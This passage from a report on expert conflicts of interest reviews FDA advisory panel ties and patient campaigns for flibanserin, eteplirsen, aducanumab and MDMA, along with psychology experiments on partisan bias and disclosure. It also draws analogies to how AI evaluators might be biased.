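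GAO mainly criticized the FDA for secrecy about how it screens for financial conflicts. The FDA used to publish a step-by-step test for these conflicts, which generally ruled out members with interests worth more than $50,000. It withdrew the test in 2019 to update it and had not published a replacement by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the guidance, publish its current method in the meantime, and explain how it screens guest speakers. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, agreed.

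The audit did not test whether ties affected votes. The number of recusals, 15 in 496 invitations, could be low because the FDA invites people without conflicts or because it tolerates the conflicts they have. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the screening is without the missing criteria.

The screening also focuses on personal finances, although a member can have an indirect tie through an organization. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At 11%, the funders included the sponsor of the drug under review. The FDA treats active involvement in a sponsor-funded group as an appearance issue, but the "Other Involvements" section of its disclosure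 form, which covers such involvement, takes up about 2% of the form's space and does not explicitly mention organizations. Many of these affiliations were not disclosed at the meetings.

Such a representative may receive nothing personally and may sincerely believe that patients need the drug. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these members voted differently, so the percentages measure only how common the ties are.

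### What voting records cannot show

When researchers recount a vote without a conflicted member, they do not remove that member's influence on the discussion, which may have changed other members' votes. The FDA has described a member's contribution to the discussion as "the main impact each member provides". If a member with a tie to the sponsor persuades several colleagues, members with and without ties vote more alike, so a comparison of the two groups shows less bias even though the tie had more influence.

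Lurie and colleagues' comparison of whole panels could in principle have detected this, but it covered only 76 votes on very different drugs. Discussion can also improve a verdict. *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, which uses meeting transcripts and a model of how panels learn, found that deliberation made decisions significantly more accurate. A rule that excluded experts with ties from the discussion could therefore remove useful knowledge along with any bias.

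People without a vote can also influence the discussion. Gentilini and colleagues found that public speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony, a much more consistent result than any for committee members. Most of the 1,481 public testimonies at 155 meetings from 2015 to 2023 supported approval, according to HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval*. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances of a sponsor flying a speaker in. Committee members might discount such testimony or be moved by it, and vote counts don't show which.

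The choice of question can affect every vote on a panel. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's wording varied substantially between meetings with the same purpose. The agency asked some panels whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks, and others whether approval should "be delayed" until a trial's results arrived. A member who thinks a drug is promising could answer yes to both questions. Members with and without financial ties answer the same question, so comparing their votes cannot show whether it favoured the sponsor.

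An approval vote also combines several judgments. A member may vote yes because harm seems unlikely (a low p in the rule for releasing or waiting) or because patients badly need the drug (a high V). Lurie and Ackerley used one question per meeting and preferred questions about overall approval over those about safety or effectiveness alone. Their results therefore cannot show whether a financial tie made members think a drug was safer or made them more willing to accept its dangers.

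These records also cover only the ties that the FDA allowed, so researchers cannot observe how recused members would have voted. Lurie and colleagues suspected that stricter screening of sponsor ties might explain why they found no effect from those ties. Even this limited evidence depends on the FDA continuing to hold votes. The consumer group CSPI (2024) argued for keeping the votes in testimony to the agency, after the commissioner at the time had called for less emphasis on their outcome.

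The data don't include panel members' beliefs. Ackerley and colleagues left "intellectual conflicts" out of both reports because such conflicts are difficult to quantify. The FDA's form covers shares, grants and relationships, but not whether a member has publicly championed a treatment or regards the sponsor as the patients' last hope.

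## Drug advisory panels facing a sponsor with a cause

Patients, campaigners and the sponsor can also bring hope for a treatment to a panel from outside. For flibanserin, eteplirsen, aducanumab and MDMA, advisory committees heard a powerful story about what approval would mean, but the data were weak or disputed. These stories resemble mission narratives because they are much more about why the drug matters than whether it works.

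### Flibanserin and "Even the Score"

Flibanserin is a daily pill for hypoactive sexual desire disorder (HSDD), a distressing loss of sexual desire. Boehringer Ingelheim first developed it as an antidepressant, without success. An FDA staff document by Dunn, Blair and colleagues (2015), *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Review*, gives the drug's later history. In June 2010 an advisory panel voted 10–1 that the company had not shown the drug worked for HSDD, and 11–0 that its balance of benefits and risks was unacceptable. The FDA refused to approve it. Boehringer sold the drug to a small company, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, which submitted a third trial, but the FDA refused approval again in 2013.

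Flibanserin's benefit was small. Women taking it had between 0.5 and 1 more satisfying sexual events a month than women taking a placebo. In the third trial, which asked women to recall the past four weeks, their desire rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than with a placebo, on a scale from 1.2 to 6. Daily diaries had not shown a significant rise. About a fifth of users had fatigue, sleepiness or sedation. In a study made up almost entirely of men, 23 people took the drug with the amount of alcohol in two cans of beer, and four of them needed treatment for low blood pressure or fainting.

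Accusations of gender bias followed the 2013 refusal. Sprout helped create and fund Even the Score, a group that called itself a "campaign for women's sexual health equity", according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*. The group said the FDA had approved 26 drugs for men's sexual problems and none for women's, but the 26 included many versions of testosterone. The FDA counted five drugs for male sexual dysfunction and said none of them treated low desire, BioPharma Dive reported.

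When Sprout returned in 2015, more than 30 members of the public urged the panel to support the drug (Medical Xpress, 2015). Sprout had flown some of them in, according to The Week's *FDA panel backs 'female Viagra' approval, controversially*. In *NOW Testifies before FDA Committee* (O'Neill, 2015), the president of the National Organization for Women began her testimony by calling equality for women "a fundamental principle".

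Of the FDA panel's 24 members, 18 chose approval with extra measures to control the risks, six chose refusal, and none chose the third option, approval with ordinary labelling. Some of those in favour said the lack of any approved treatment had influenced them, according to BioCentury's *Addyi flibanserin regulatory update*. *Drug for Low Sex Drive in Women?* (Akst) quotes one who thought the unmet need justified approving a drug with "rather modest benefit".

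That is a legitimate argument about V, the value of releasing now, because a weak drug is worth more to patients who have no other. The number of drugs for men doesn't affect V, since a woman with HSDD gains the same from flibanserin whether men have five drugs or 26. The campaign made both claims together, and the vote does not show which of them persuaded anyone.

In a later article in the medical journal *JAMA*, three panel members described a "politically charged atmosphere" and wrote that the panel had hardly discussed Sprout's switch from daily diaries to four-week recall. Fierce Biotech's *Female libido drug lobbying sparks a backlash as FDA decision looms* quotes the article at length. According to Mad in America's *Members of FDA Advisory Committee Offer Perspectives on Flibanserin Approval in JAMA*, two of the three had voted for approval with restrictions, so the criticism did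 not come only from members who lost the vote.

Several changes besides the campaign could help explain the swing from 0–11 in 2010 to 18–6 in 2015. Sprout had a third trial and more safety data. The FDA had added a second committee, on drug safety, and a middle voting option that may have attracted doubtful members. The FDA's change of mind between 2013 and 2015 is a closer comparison, because Sprout submitted no new evidence of efficacy in that time. It did submit a study the agency had requested, which found no effect on driving the next morning. A statement by ISSWSH (2016), a professional society for women's sexual health, attributes the favourable vote to such additional studies. Larkin, a doctor who served as scientific chair of Even the Score, likewise says that the FDA decided "based on science, not politics".

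The FDA approved flibanserin in August 2015 over the objections of some of its reviewers. The official responsible, Hylton Joffe, cited the women who had responded well, the lack of alternatives and the restrictions on prescribing, as Owings reported in *Addyi Sexual Desire Drug Received Dissent From Reviewers Before Approval*. Another company then agreed to buy Sprout for $1 billion. Even the Score had promised to keep working for equality in sexual health, but it posted nothing on its website after a victory video the next day, according to The Hastings Center's *The Score is Even*.

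In December 2025 the FDA extended the drug's approval to postmenopausal women under 65. Public Citizen, which had opposed the drug from the start because of its risks, had already classified it as "Do Not Use".

### Eteplirsen and the families

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. The drug eteplirsen is meant to help the body make some dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Its sponsor, Sarepta Therapeutics, compared 12 treated boys with 13 untreated boys from earlier records, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel doubts Sarepta has shown eteplirsen's efficacy* (2016). The treated boys walked 162 metres further in six minutes, BioPharma Dive reports, but FDA staff thought the two groups were not comparable and the gap could reflect ordinary variation in the disease.

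The result of a walking test depends on effort, and someone has to decide whether a boy can still attempt it. The FDA asked the panel whether those decisions had been objective enough for a fair comparison. Five members voted yes, seven voted no and one abstained, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review. A family's hopes could therefore have affected the data before the family addressed the panel.

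The hearing on April 25, 2016, lasted more than 11 hours. Over 900 patients, relatives and carers attended, 42 of them from Britain, according to Duchenne UK's *FDA AdComm for Eteplirsen*. They often applauded Sarepta's scientists and rebuked the regulators, KQED reported. After the vote, Sarepta said it remained committed to "our mission of bringing a treatment to the Duchenne community". The families had far more at stake than the company, and many would surely have campaigned without its encouragement. It is unclear how much Sarepta contributed to their travel.

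The panel rejected both main claims. It voted 6–7 on whether Sarepta had substantial evidence that the drug produced enough dystrophin to predict a benefit, according to Xconomy's *Near-Term FDA Nod Unlikely For Duchenne Drug After Negative Vote*. It voted 3–7, with three abstentions, on whether the comparison with untreated boys was substantial evidence that the drug worked.

Before voting, panel members asked whether patients' testimony should influence their votes on the studies, according to RAPS (2016). Duchenne UK reports that the three who abstained said parents' testimony had moved them and left them undecided. This is the most direct evidence in the four cases that testimony affected votes. If all three had voted yes, the panel would still have voted against the drug, 7–6.

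The argument continued inside the FDA for months. Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug centre, who had spoken to the panel just before the vote, decided in favour of approval. Ellis Unger, who directed the office responsible for the drug, appealed the decision in July. The FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) includes an August 8 memo in which Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, described the dispute to the commissioner. In September the agency granted accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it changes something, such as a protein level, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The panel had voted, by a margin of one, that the dystrophin evidence did not meet this standard. Under accelerated approval, the company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

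### Aducanumab and the first drug to slow Alzheimer's disease

Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and its supporters hoped it would be the first drug to slow the disease. In 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail. On further analysis, one trial, EMERGE, favoured the drug, but the other, ENGAGE, still did not.

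The FDA then worked unusually closely with Biogen. The two held the first meeting of a "collaborative workstream" on July 2, 2019, according to documents that the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce published as *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). They also wrote a joint briefing document for the November 2020 panel meeting, where the panel's 11 members answered four questions. The vote counts come from BioSpace (2020) and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

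| Question, in short | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving ENGAGE aside, is EMERGE strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small early trial support its effectiveness? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that it affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all this, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the main evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The first question asked the panel to judge EMERGE "without regard for" the trial that had failed. Members objected to this framing, and some found it hard to tell the FDA's views from Biogen's in the joint document, as Oakes (2020) reported in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. The FDA's own staff also disagreed with each other, producing a critical statistical review and a glowing clinical one, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. This may have made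 it easier for the panel to resist, because members could find the case against the drug in the agency's own papers.

After the vote, Alzheimer's groups arranged a "listening session" with FDA leaders. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* quotes Peter Stein, head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, who said patients were "willing to accept some uncertainty" for a drug that might help them. On June 7, 2021, the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid. Nobody had asked the panel to vote on whether reducing amyloid was likely to slow decline. The panel's third question came closest, but it asked only whether the drug affected the disease's biology.

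The FDA told the panel's chairman about the approval in a memo, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). In it, the agency thanked the committee for its insight into the "unique challenges faced by Alzheimer's disease patients", although the committee had mostly voted on whether the data showed a benefit. In February 2024 Biogen announced that it would take the drug off the market for financial reasons and wind down its trials, according to an update to *Aducanumab Setback?* (Gutis, 2020). The company therefore never confirmed the benefit that the FDA had assumed when it approved the drug.

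### MDMA and a sponsor that began as a cause

Lykos Therapeutics asked the FDA to approve MDMA (ecstasy) combined with psychotherapy as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The company grew out of the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies, a nonprofit that had applied to study the treatment in 2001 and spun off a company in 2014, according to The Microdose. Campaigners for MDMA created its sponsor, whereas Sprout bought a drug and then helped organize a campaign for it. This makes the Lykos case the most similar to an AI company founded to carry out a mission.

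Most people can tell whether they have taken MDMA. When this happens in a trial, researchers call it "functional unblinding". Participants who know they got the drug may expect to recover and report that they did, while those who know they got the placebo may be disappointed. The FDA's *Questions* (2024) to the panel listed this problem first, followed by how long the effect lasted and how much the therapy contributed. Hope for the treatment could affect the results themselves, as with the walking test for eteplirsen.

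On June 4, 2024, the panel voted 9–2 that the data did not show the treatment worked, and 10–1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks even with the FDA's proposed safety measures, Managed Healthcare Executive reported. The apparent effects were large enough that some members were uncomfortable rejecting it. "It felt strange to vote no," the statistician Satish Iyengar told Scientific American, but "there were just too many problems with it". In August the FDA declined to approve the treatment and asked for another large trial.

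### Who speaks at the hearings

Audiences at these hearings are usually sympathetic, though the scenes at the flibanserin and eteplirsen hearings were extreme. Leah Rand and colleagues analysed 1,481 public testimonies from 2015 to 2023 and found that 82% favoured approval, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*. Patients and their families gave 48% of the testimonies and clinicians gave 21%. Among patients who had taken the drug and their relatives, 99% of testimonies favoured approval. The only group that mostly opposed approval was public health advocates with no link to a particular disease, who gave 13% of the testimonies and opposed the drug in 72% of them.

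Speakers disclosed a conflict of interest in 43% of cases, though the FDA encourages but does not require disclosure. For patients and families, the conflict was usually paid travel. Rand told the Harvard Gazette, in *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025), that most patients could not otherwise afford to reach a weekday meeting in suburban Maryland. Paid travel is a much weaker reason to praise a drug than a salary, but the sponsor can choose whose travel to fund.

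Speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug. Given the other figures, that implies support of about 87% among them and 78% among the other speakers, an odds ratio of roughly 1.8. The link is much weaker than in the earlier studies Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, perhaps because Rand and colleagues counted so many travel payments, or because some speakers who reported no conflict had one.

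MDedge's *Speakers at FDA advisory meetings have hidden conflicts* reports that nearly a quarter of public speakers at 15 meetings about anaesthetics and painkillers had conflicts, and that about 20% of those conflicts were undisclosed. *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers* (2016) describes a study of 103 speakers at meetings about cancer drugs, a third of whom reported financial ties. Only six spoke against a drug, and none of the six had ties. With so few critics, this would happen by chance about one time in twelve even if ties had no effect on whether speakers opposed a drug.

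Many patient groups also depend on industry. Kanter and Mankowitz cite estimates that 68% of them, and 83% of the largest, receive money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. They also found that a consumer representative with an active role in an industry-funded group attended 89% of the nervous system committee meetings they examined. That committee still opposed both eteplirsen and aducanumab.

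None of these studies shows that testimony changes votes. Rand said her team could not link speakers' testimony to panels' recommendations because panels consider so much other evidence. The team is now interviewing committee members about what they hear from patients and whether it influences them. Their answers will help, though members may misjudge what persuaded them.

### What patients know

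The best argument for hearing patients is that the data cannot show how bad a disease is to live with, or how much risk is worth taking for a small improvement. Someone with a fatal disease may reasonably accept a danger that a healthy panel member would reject. Patients who joined clinical trials can also describe the effects of a drug that almost nobody else has taken. Patients can help a panel judge V and H, the size of a possible harm. They may also notice side effects that a trial failed to record, which is relevant to p, the probability of harm.

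Their testimony is much less useful for deciding whether a drug works. Suppose that 1,000 people take a drug that does nothing, and 200 of them feel better anyway. If one in 20 of those 200 speaks at the hearing, and one in 400 of the other 800, the panel hears ten people who praise the drug and two who do not. The hearing for an effective drug would be very similar. In Rand's data, nearly all the patients who speak about a drug they have taken support it, so their support does little to separate good drugs from bad ones. Rand wonders where the patients with bad experiences are.

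Stein's remark about uncertainty shows how easily the two uses of testimony can be confused. Patients who accept uncertainty are telling the FDA how to weigh a possible benefit, which gives it no more reason to believe that the benefit exists. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* notes that Congress has required the agency to involve patients more but has not said how much weight to give their views against evidence of efficacy.

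Testimony can also be informative in ways the speakers did not intend. Many of the women who spoke for flibanserin had been through menopause or had conditions such as cancer, so the proposed approval would not have covered them. The three panel members who wrote in *JAMA* thought this strengthened the concern that doctors would prescribe the drug to women it was not meant for.

Some critics want to ban speakers with industry funding. A complete ban may be unlawful, according to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, because federal law gives "interested persons" a right to appear before advisory committees or file statements, subject to reasonable rules. When too many people ask to speak, the FDA can hold a lottery, and the article suggests that the agency might consider conflicts of interest when allotting places.

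### Where the pressure may have worked

| Drug and year of panel | Deciding or closest vote (yes–no–undecided) | FDA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flibanserin, 2010 | 0–11–0 | Refused in 2010 and 2013 |
| Flibanserin, 2015 | 18–6–0 | Approved in 2015 with restrictions |
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | 6–7–0 on dystrophin, 3–7–3 on effectiveness | Accelerated approval in 2016 |
| Aducanumab, 2020 | 0–10–1 | Accelerated approval in 2021 |
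| MDMA, 2024 | 1–10–0 | Refused in 2024 |

Only the 2015 flibanserin panel sided with the campaigners. The eteplirsen and aducanumab panels said no, but the FDA approved both drugs. If the stories had an effect, it was probably greater on the agency's leaders than on outside experts. That would fit Daval and colleagues' finding that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was more likely to favour approval.

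FDA leaders had more contact than the panels with the people telling the stories. A panel hears a few hours of testimony, but FDA officials had worked with Biogen for more than a year before the aducanumab meeting and met patient groups after it. Leaders also answer to Congress, and members of Congress had written letters supporting flibanserin. But leaders are also responsible for weighing public need, and the law gives them discretion that a panel answering a narrow question does not have. An official who approved eteplirsen because the boys had no alternative may have judged the science exactly as the panel did but put a higher value on V.

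The MDMA decision shows that the FDA can refuse a drug despite a long campaign and a committed sponsor. Either of two differences from the other three drugs could explain the refusal. The FDA had itself drawn attention to the main weakness in the MDMA trials, and its decision agreed with the panel's. Post-traumatic stress disorder also has existing treatments, while the other three drugs had little or no competition for the patients they were meant to help.

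Four selected cases cannot prove that a story caused any of these decisions, and these four are famous because people fought over them. Three of the four negative panel verdicts in the table were followed by an eventual approval, compared with a third of all the new drugs that panels opposed in Daval and colleagues' data. Campaigns may also be strongest where the evidence is weak, since a drug with excellent results doesn't need one. A better test would compare many drugs with similar data but different amounts of campaigning, and record what panel members and officials thought before the campaign reached them.

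Such a test is becoming harder to run. Rand said in December 2025 that the FDA had cancelled nearly all its advisory committee meetings under the current administration. Commissioner Marty Makary had promised not to seat anyone with an industry conflict of interest. But the agency had also convened ad hoc panels on some of the administration's favoured topics, and Rand thought their members had apparent intellectual conflicts.

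## How ties and shared beliefs bias experts who mean to be fair

Experts with an intellectual conflict usually believe their own judgment is sound, and most do not want to mislead anyone. Psychologists have studied how such people can still favour one side. Their experiments involve company valuations, criminal cases and jars of coins rather than AI, but they allow researchers to assign people a side and measure how far their judgments move, which is not possible with the drug panel records.

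### How a careful review becomes one-sided

The bias starts when a reviewer comes to prefer one conclusion, perhaps because of an employer, a friend or a cause. The reviewer sees no reason to look further at evidence that supports this conclusion, but looks for flaws in evidence that contradicts it and often finds some, because most evidence has flaws. The reviewer later remembers each of these decisions as sensible.

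Suppose a reviewer has ten test results of equal strength, five suggesting that a system is safe and five that it is dangerous. Each result doubles the odds in its own direction, so together they leave the odds even. Two results on each side have a disqualifying flaw that a close look would reveal. A reviewer who rechecks all ten discards four and still has even odds, but one who rechecks only the unwelcome results, those suggesting danger, discards two of them and keeps all five that suggest safety. The odds of safety are then 2⁵ to 2³, or 4 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

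Both discarded results were flawed, so the biased reviewer can defend every decision. The error is in what the reviewer didn't check. An AI evaluator could make the same error by checking for cheating whenever a model succeeds at a dangerous task, but not for broken software when the model fails.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) discusses several psychological causes of bias. Once people have defended a position, arguments for it come to mind more easily. People who first read a file from one side's point of view find it hard to recall the contents neutrally later. People also tend to bring their private beliefs into line with what they have said in public. This happens largely outside awareness, so an honest effort to be objective may not undo it.

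### Buyers, sellers and their agents

Moore and colleagues tested whether people who had taken a side could then judge impartially. They recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, and divided them into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The buyer and seller each published a valuation, and their agents endorsed it or suggested changes. The experimenters then asked the agents for private estimates that were as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their estimate came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

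A second experiment with another 112 people used nearly the same procedure. The table gives the agents' private estimates in millions of dollars and how far the agents thought their role had moved them.

| Agents | Private estimate | Distance from the professors' value | Agents' guess at their own bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers', first experiment | 9.8 | −4.2 | −0.1 |
| Sellers', first experiment | 17.6 | +3.6 | +0.9 |
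| Buyers', second experiment | 11.3 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| Sellers', second experiment | 16.5 | +2.5 | +1.1 |

The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. They were also overconfident. In the second experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' value, but only 25% were.

In the first experiment, agents' private estimates did not differ detectably with how they were paid. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped that the client would reward them with future business. Even agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients. But there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

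The second experiment gave every agent a fixed fee and varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met the client, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes chatting with them about hometowns and hobbies. Agents who never met their clients were biased towards them by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.11).

The reward for accuracy was only three dollars, and a larger one might have made the agents more accurate. The agents had also seen their clients' valuations before giving their own, so some may have stayed close to those numbers. But the agents' role still affected their valuations after Moore and colleagues controlled for what the clients had said.

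Professionals showed a smaller effect. Moore and colleagues asked 139 auditors from a large accounting firm to judge five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21% (p = 0.04). This gap appeared even though the auditors had reason to watch for bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

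No auditors judged the cases without a client, so the result does not show whether one group was too lenient or the other too strict. The exercise was also done on paper, so the auditors did not risk a lawsuit or the loss of a fee.

### Forensic experts who thought one side had hired them

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports the most realistic experiment. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from the same case files, but deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and the rest into believing they were working for the defence.

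According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts first received free training on two common instruments, one for measuring psychopathy and one for estimating the risk of reoffending. Three weeks later they returned to score files for $100 each. A retired lawyer spent 15 minutes presenting the case for the side he claimed to represent, then left. Only four of the experts guessed that the job was not real.

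The prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did on the psychopathy checklist, which has a maximum of 40. When Murrie and colleagues compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. The bias was smaller on the other instrument, which leaves less to the expert's judgment.

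The largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed bias.

The lawyer's talk is the closest thing in these experiments to a mission narrative, since it explained to experts why one side's work mattered. Its effect is impossible to separate from the effect of being paid by that side, because every expert both heard the talk and was paid.

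Most of the experts could not see the bias in themselves. When Murrie and colleagues later showed them how their scores compared, experts in public jobs thought private practitioners would be the ones vulnerable to it, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced experts.

### What later experiments found

Attempts to reproduce this kind of bias have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe Canadian research that found similar differences in psychopathy scores. They also describe two teams that gave mock experts letters from the defence or the prosecution before they judged a witness. The first team found a bias, but the second, using the same materials, did not.

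Otzipka and Volbert then ran an experiment with 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess a witness's credibility. Each read about a suspected case of child sexual abuse after receiving a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Those working for the alleged victim's side rated the allegation about 27 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those working for the defence rated it about 20. The difference among the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The experiment had fewer participants than planned, so this result is weak evidence that there was no bias.

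The bias was a little clearer in the evidence that participants called most important. Those working for the defence chose more items that cast doubt on the allegation than those working for the victim (p = 0.047). They also found the case easier than those working for the court, who had read a letter presenting both sides. A reviewer may find a case easy only because they have heard one side of it. Half of the participants used a structured method for comparing explanations, but the method made no detectable difference to either result.

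All the credibility ratings were low, perhaps because German experts must rule out every other explanation before they call a statement credible. A strict burden of proof may limit how much an expert's side influences the verdict, even when it influences which evidence the expert notices. Despite its title, Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarizes research in which experts were more likely to favour their side when the evidence was not blatantly flawed, since everyone reacts the same way to an obvious defect.

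### Whether experts choose their side first

In real trials, unlike in an experiment, lawyers and experts can choose whom they work with. Opposing experts often give scores that favour their own side, but Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, point out that lawyers may have picked experts who already agreed with them. Their experiment shows that taking a job can change an expert's judgment, but not how much of the disagreement in real courts comes from selection.

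Experts' beliefs influence which jobs they accept. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whether they would work on such cases. About two-thirds would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and a fifth would refuse all three. Another 9% would accept work from the defence but not the prosecution, and this group opposed the death penalty most strongly. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence.

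Neal suggests that this filtering could help explain why experts seem partisan, but the effect in her data appears small. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher scores mean more support for the death penalty, the 140 psychologists willing to work for the prosecution averaged 3.33 and the 158 willing to work for the defence averaged 3.18. Self-selection alone therefore gives the two sides almost the same pool of experts, though lawyers could still create a large difference by choosing carefully within it.

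AI evaluation might filter people more strongly than death penalty work does. Someone who thinks that nobody should build frontier AI may refuse to work with any developer, just as some psychologists refused all death penalty cases. The remaining evaluators would be more comfortable with developers' plans than AI safety experts as a whole, even if no developer had changed any evaluator's mind.

### Advisers who disclosed a conflict

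Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that experts' advice can get worse when the people relying on it are told about the experts' ties. Such disclosure is an obvious response if experts cannot see their own bias. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the details of the experiment.

The 147 participants, all students, acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers closely examined jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average, and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read the advice, and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimate was too high, and only some of their estimators learned of this.

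| Adviser's incentive | Advice | Adviser's private estimate | Estimator's estimate | Estimator's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate, disclosed | $16.48 | $15.62 | $14.21 | $1.64 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.79 | $16.81 | $1.59 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $16.95 | $18.14 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the figure advisers gave by $4 but their private estimates by only 16 cents. Estimators became more sceptical, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the estimator to discount their advice, or because they feel free to do so once the estimator has been warned.

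Unlike Moore and colleagues' agents, whose private estimates were strongly biased, Cain's advisers mostly knew better than the advice they gave. Disclosure therefore seems to have encouraged deliberate exaggeration, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts who sincerely believe their verdicts.

The effect on advisers has held up in at least one similar setting. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain and colleagues repeated the test with house prices and 261 people. The houses had sold for about $190,000. Advisers with a hidden incentive suggested about $236,000 on average, and those who disclosed it suggested about $255,000. Sunita Sah reran this experiment in 2019 and again found more biased advice after disclosure, but she found little or no sign that disclosure changed the recipients' estimates.

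Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest typically reduced bias among practising financial and medical advisers. Among people playing the role of adviser, disclosure tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice. Sah argues that disclosure reminds advisers of what their role demands, which could be putting the client first or looking after themselves. AI evaluation is new and its norms are still forming, so neither result clearly applies to it.

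Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure the person receiving the advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that people trusted advice less after learning of a conflict, but worried that rejecting it would look like an accusation. This happened with both financial and non-financial conflicts.

### Moral seduction in auditing

Auditors may work with the same client for years, far longer than the hour or two an experiment lasts. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the gradual build-up of pressures that leads professionals to slant their conclusions without realizing it. American companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, and accounting firms have also sold them consulting services. On this theory, most auditors sincerely think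 outsiders exaggerate the problem.

Small concessions can add up to one that an expert would have rejected at the start. Suppose an auditor would object to accounts that overstated profit by 10%, but each year accepts a 2% stretch as a matter of judgment, using last year's approved method as the starting point. After five years the overstatement is just over 10% (1.02⁵ − 1), though no single decision seemed serious to the auditor. A reviewer who compares each new AI risk report with the last one, instead of with a fixed standard, could drift in the same way.

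The scandals that prompted the theory of unintentional bias are not good evidence for it. Regulators found that Arthur Andersen had conspired to hide accurate accounts at Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, so the misconduct was deliberate. The experiment with auditors supports the claim that a client can sway honest professionals, but it used one imagined assignment and did not test whether their judgment drifts over years.

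Moore and colleagues also explain why reforms tend to be weak. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed strict limits on the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Accounting firms lobbied hard and increased their political donations, and the final rule let them keep selling consulting as long as clients disclosed the fees. After Enron collapsed in 2001, a 2002 law brought in tougher rules, but clients could still keep the same audit firm as long as the lead partner rotated.

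### Cultural capture in finance and AI policy

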